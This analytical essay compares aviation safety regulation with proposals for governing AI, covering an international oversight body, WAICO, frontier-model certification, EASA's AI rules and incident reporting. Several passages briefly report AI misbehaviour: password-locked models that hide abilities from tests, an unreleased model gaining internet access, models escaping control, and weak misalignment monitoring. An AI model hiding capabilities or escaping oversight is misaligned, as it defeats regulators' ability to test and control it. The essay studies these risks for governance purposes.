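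To adjust the limit, the IAIO would need to know how efficient the best methods had become, but companies keep those methods secret. Trager and colleagues reply that a regulator can estimate efficiency from a model's training compute and test scores without seeing the algorithm. This seems right for the limit, but it does not help with standards that draw directly on secret techniques.

The plan protects secrets mainly by having national regulators, not the IAIO, inspect the leading companies. For the remaining risks, it borrows from the IAEA, which accepts intelligence from governments but limits which staff can see it and punishes leaks. A country could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason for it. The paper predicts that these measures would reduce the problem but not solve it, and that some governments would still withhold information that others needed.

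This protection has a drawback, because an organisation that cannot look inside the companies must judge a regulator by its laws, staff and procedures. The FAA was one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX without understanding its flight-control software. An audit of the United States would probably not have found that mistake. Jurisdictional certification is better at finding countries with hardly any oversight than at finding a serious error by a capable regulator, and for now most of the leading AI companies are in countries that could afford a capable regulator.

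### What the accident figures can prove

Trager and colleagues cite aviation's safety record as a reason to think a similar system could work for AI. They report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew enormously. The risk to each passenger therefore fell much further than the number of accidents.

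These figures are consistent with ICAO having made flying safer, but they cannot show how much of the improvement it caused. Jet engines, radar, and better weather forecasting and pilot training all arrived in the same period. The starting year fell during a world war, and single years can be unusually good or bad. Nearly every country joined, so there is also no comparison group.

The timing of aviation's audits and assessments is a bigger problem for the IAIO. The FAA began assessing countries in 1992, and ICAO's mandatory audits began in 1999. Flying had already become far safer by then, so audits and market restrictions cannot explain most of the improvement since 1944. A more useful test would compare countries that lost market access after a poor assessment with similar countries that did not, and see whose oversight and accident rates improved.

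According to the paper, the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. This suggests that such pressure can get governments to change their laws and procedures, which is what the IAIO would need first. These figures do not show that money laundering fell, which the paper describes as hard to measure.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. More followed, including Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By early August,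 SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, the United Kingdom or any EU member state.

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. In August it was still settling its leadership. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as independent of the UN system, although one of its aims is to support the UN's work on AI. Its other priorities are to help developing countries build AI skills and to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it. None of these aims involves auditing or certifying a country's oversight of AI.

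Huang's article, published eight days after the signing, describes a much stronger organisation under the same name. It would set binding safety standards by treaty, monitor whether countries complied, and run a facility for evaluating frontier models. Countries would begin with a general convention and add protocols as they reached agreement. Huang wants expert committees like ICAO's but considers expert bodies too weak on their own, because they can recommend standards but not enforce them. This view fits poorly with the credit the same Völkerrechtsblog article gives to ICAO's duty to notify differences. The proposal also doesn't explain why the most advanced AI countries would agree to be bound.

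The World Internet Conference group is more cautious about borrowing from other fields. In its November 2025 framework, the group writes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". It argues that AI systems can act autonomously, keep changing and spread across many sectors, so their risks are harder to contain and define than those in aviation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-leads the group, also co-wrote the IAIO proposal. The two positions are compatible because Trager and colleagues adapt ICAO's system rather than copy it.

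The roles of these institutions are easy to confuse. In its account of aviation, the group credits ICAO and the IMO with investigating accidents and assessing airworthiness. ICAO sets standards for both, but countries normally investigate accidents themselves, and authorities such as EASA and the FAA assess aircraft. The group recommends that major economies recognise each other's test results and certificates for high-risk uses of AI. That is closer to the arrangement between EASA and the FAA than to anything ICAO does, and it would not require a new world organisation.

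WAICO could take on audits later, because its Council can create subsidiary bodies. China's market is large enough to give audit results some force if Beijing made market access depend on them. But the organisation promises to respect national sovereignty, and many of its members joined to gain access to AI technology. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and it leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese standards. An audit system among these members would cover China's AI developers but no American ones.

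## Whether general-purpose AI can be certified like an aircraft

A type certificate works because an airliner has a fixed design, a defined use, and safety that engineers can quantify. An airliner also endangers the public only once it is in service, and regulators have learned what to look for from a long record of accidents. General-purpose AI models partly meet some of these conditions and barely meet others.

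### What a type certificate takes for granted

A type certificate covers a design, and each aircraft has to match it. In one respect a trained model fits this better than an airliner does, because every copy has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But as Ansari (2026) describes in *Beyond Training*, a model can gain abilities after training when it uses more computing power on each answer, or when developers connect it to tools and a lasting memory. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons for longer. Customers can also fine-tune some models (train them further on new data), which can remove built-in safeguards. A certificate for the weights alone would not cover these changes, while a certificate for the whole product would need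 revision whenever the developer added a tool.

An airliner's approval also comes with limits on weight, speed and altitude, and its tests have to cover only that range. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot set such limits, because a hospital and a software company may use the same model for unrelated tasks. A regulator could certify a hiring tool built on the model, but that would establish little about the model's other uses, or about what it does for people trying to misuse it.

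A prototype airliner needs a permit to fly and can kill its test crew, but it carries no passengers until its design is certified. An AI model can do harm before any customer has used it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues point out in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thieves could steal an unreleased model, or it could escape its developer's control. Companies may also run their best models internally for long periods to speed up their own research, with broad permissions and out of regulators' sight. A certificate required only before sale would come too late to address these risks.

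Airworthiness rules also draw on decades of experience with what goes wrong. US rules, for example, require a way for cabin crew to enter the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. AI regulators have only a few years of incidents to draw on, and the worst outcomes they worry about have not happened. They might therefore write rules assuming that future harms will resemble past ones.

### One in a billion flight hours

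Under EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, each type of catastrophic failure should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour, and no single fault may cause such a failure. A catastrophic failure is one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

The figure came from the accident record. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Sharing the risk equally among them gives:

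10^-6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

No manufacturer can prove through test flights that a failure will occur at most once in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that rate, it would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This method works only if the failure rates are known and the channels are independent. The 737 MAX software read one sensor at a time, so it had no second channel to protect against a faulty reading.

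A general-purpose model provides few of the inputs such a calculation needs. It has no natural unit of exposure like the flight hour, since one session may produce a recipe and another a week of unsupervised programming. All copies share the same weights, and therefore the same flaws, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Many of the worst outcomes also depend on how hard people try to cause them, which no laboratory test can measure.

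Aviation does not apply the one-in-a-billion figure directly to software either. Software fails when circumstances expose a mistake in its design, not because it wears out, so regulators set a "development assurance level" according to how bad a failure would be, and demand stricter development at higher levels. Regulators could therefore manage without an exact failure probability for AI. As Kierans and colleagues note, the aviation software standard DO-178C also requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. The lack of traceability in AI is a bigger problem, because nobody writes a neural network's behaviour line by line from a list of requirements.

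### A certification scheme for frontier models

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) makes a detailed case for certifying the most capable models. It adapts the FAA's type-certification process for use by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration. Salvador argues that developers already work in stages like those of an aircraft project, and that only a few can afford to train such models. These companies also have a strong reason to comply, because they release a new model every year or two and one that lost the regulator's trust would quickly fall behind. Aircraft makers seek approval for new designs much less often, which Salvador thinks may help explain why Boeing was willing to risk evading the rules.

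The company first reports how much computing power it plans to use. Projects above 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, need the agency's permission before training starts. The company must describe the model's architecture, data and planned use, and predict how capable the model will be at set points during training. It must also show that its safety measures and data-centre security are adequate for a model that capable. This stage addresses theft and other dangers that arise before release.

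During training, the agency compares the model's test results with the predictions. If the model turns out much more capable than expected, the company has to tighten security, and the agency can order a pause. Meanwhile, the agency and the company agree on a certification basis, which lists the requirements for release, and a plan for testing each one. The requirements depend on where the company intends to deploy the model, which partly makes up for the model's lack of a defined use. A model for a few trusted employees faces different tests from a public chatbot.

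The company then runs the tests and uses the results to argue that the model meets each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests, ideally without revealing which ones, and may add its own. If the company fine-tunes the model to fix a problem, it must repeat a large share of the tests, which helps keep the design fixed.

An approved model receives a deployment card listing its permitted uses, and all other uses are illegal. After release, the company and the agency keep testing the model with the latest tools and techniques. The company also reports incidents, and the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate. These reports would also begin to build the record that AI lacks.

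The scheme does not solve the problem of measurement. Salvador proposes no set of requirements and says an adequate one would probably be longer than *Certified Safe* itself. An agency can set a maximum score on a test for biased answers, but a model could pass hundreds of such tests and still be dangerous in a way nobody had thought to test. Writing the requirements and showing that a model meets them are both "deep" challenges, according to Salvador, and need much more research before certification can work. Salvador thinks exact risk figures are out of reach for now but may not be necessary.

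Developers could also cheat on certification tests. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests, and researchers have built "password-locked" models that hide their abilities until someone enters the right phrase. The agency would need proof that the model it tested was the one in use. Salvador also rates unapproved deployment as a deep challenge, especially when a company secretly deploys a model internally.

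*Certified Safe* suggests that secret training is easier to prevent, partly because a US executive order required owners of large computing clusters to report them. The US government has since revoked that order, so the paper now looks too optimistic on this point.

### EASA's own rules for AI

EASA has to decide whether machine learning can go into aircraft, so its work is a practical test of how far aviation certification can be applied to it. The AI Act leaves most regulation of AI in aircraft to aviation rules, which under its Article 108 must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

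On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposal for such rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The agency sorts AI into four levels, numbered 0 to 3, which it set out again in a September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific:

- Level 0 systems gather and analyse information in the background, with no link to decisions.
- Level 1 systems assist a person who makes the decisions.
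- Level 2 systems act on their own under human oversight.
- Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention in real time.

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal applies to supervised learning (from labelled data) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). Reinforcement learning (by trial and error) and generative AI, which includes large language models, are to follow. Public comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet answered them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

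In June 2026, EASA released a draft of its third concept paper on AI. The paper is guidance, not law, and adds reinforcement learning, Level 3 systems and symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, quotes EASA as placing artificial general intelligence outside "what can presently be certified". The draft does cover large language models. It could allow off-the-shelf ones, but only with strict limits on how critical their task can be and a careful evaluation of their performance.

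EASA accepts that nobody can check everything a learning system might do. It asks for "learning assurance" instead of line-by-line traceability. This means evidence that the training data were accurate and representative and that the system can handle cases it has not seen. The applicant must also declare an operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a camera system that recognises runways, these could be certain kinds of runway, weather and light. EASA examines systems more closely if their failure would do more damage.

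This is a good answer to the problem of traceability, but it depends on the task being narrow. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gives examples such as spotting other aircraft, finding debris on a runway and checking a drone's delivery pad for obstacles. Engineers can describe the conditions for each task. They could do the same for a language model that searches maintenance manuals, and EASA could then certify that product, but the certification would not cover other uses of the underlying model.

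Even narrow systems have taken longer to certify than EASA expected. Avionics International (2020) reported that EASA expected to certify the first AI in an aircraft system by 2025. By 2023 EASA was applying its guidance to certification projects through special conditions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023). In October 2024 its AI programme manager still thought a Level 1 certification was possible in 2025, as Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*. A system that warns pilots of a runway overrun was among the likely first candidates. EASA's September 2026 paper lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no certified system.

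Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, write that technical and procedural barriers remain and that European and American policies still differ. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues, in their research on air traffic control, *HUCAN*, argue that certification should become continuous rather than one-off, because conventional methods assume rule-based systems that behave predictably. EASA also asks for monitoring after a system enters service.

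### Judging models inside the company

AI developers have begun to write their own assessments of catastrophic risk, and outsiders have begun to check them. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.

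METR nonetheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An aircraft certifier could not approve a design on this basis. A judgment that rests on a model's limited ability also becomes less reliable with each more capable model, whereas a wing that passes its load test stays strong enough for the same loads.

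OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after an unreleased research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, OpenAI says that it now trains such models without a live internet connection and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

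These reviews resemble the gates in Salvador's scheme, and they come early enough to deal with risks on the company's own premises. But OpenAI runs them itself. An aircraft manufacturer also produces most of the evidence for its design, but it cannot issue its own certificate. A public regulator that wanted the same control over AI would have to supervise research and internal use, perhaps with inspectors on site during training, which is closer to overseeing a nuclear plant than to approving an airliner.

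### Incident reports and independent investigators

Aviation's methods of learning from mistakes could transfer to AI more easily, since they need neither a fixed design nor a numerical target. A 2014 EU regulation requires pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers to report serious safety problems, including near misses, within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise them for honest mistakes they report. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law still applies.

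EU law requires accidents to be investigated by authorities independent of the aviation regulators, including EASA. The investigators' task is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Anyone who copies these investigations for AI is therefore borrowing from the system around EASA rather than from the agency.

The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues for bringing both practices into the AI Act. The Act already requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. But it defines a serious incident by the harm caused, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A research model that briefly reaches the internet might harm nobody and so not meet the definition, although other developers could learn a great deal from it. The AI Office also investigates breaches that can lead to fines, which gives companies a reason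 to report as little as possible.

An independent investigator could ask whether the regulator had made a mistake. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA's approval of the aircraft also needed explaining. The AI Office could face the same difficulty now that the July 2026 amendments have made it responsible for having some AI systems tested before sale.

One objection is that aviation's reporting rules mainly protect individuals, such as a pilot who admits to misreading an instrument, while AI failures often result from company decisions about deadlines or safeguards. If a company could escape a fine by reporting its own negligence, the Act would lose much of its force. Legislators could avoid this by protecting employees who report while keeping the company liable.

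Near misses are also harder to define for AI. Air traffic controllers know when two aircraft have come too close, but chatbots make harmless errors all the time, and a duty to report every error would make the few serious ones hard to find. Regulators would do better to start with a short list of events, such as stolen model weights, a model's escape from a closed test environment, or a safeguard that failed without anyone noticing.

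Investigators would also need evidence. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, but an AI system's logs belong to its developer. They may contain private conversations and may no longer exist by the time investigators request them. The law would have to require companies to keep these records and hand them over. An investigation body would also compete with the AI Office for scarce specialists, though it could start with a small staff if it investigated only the most serious cases.
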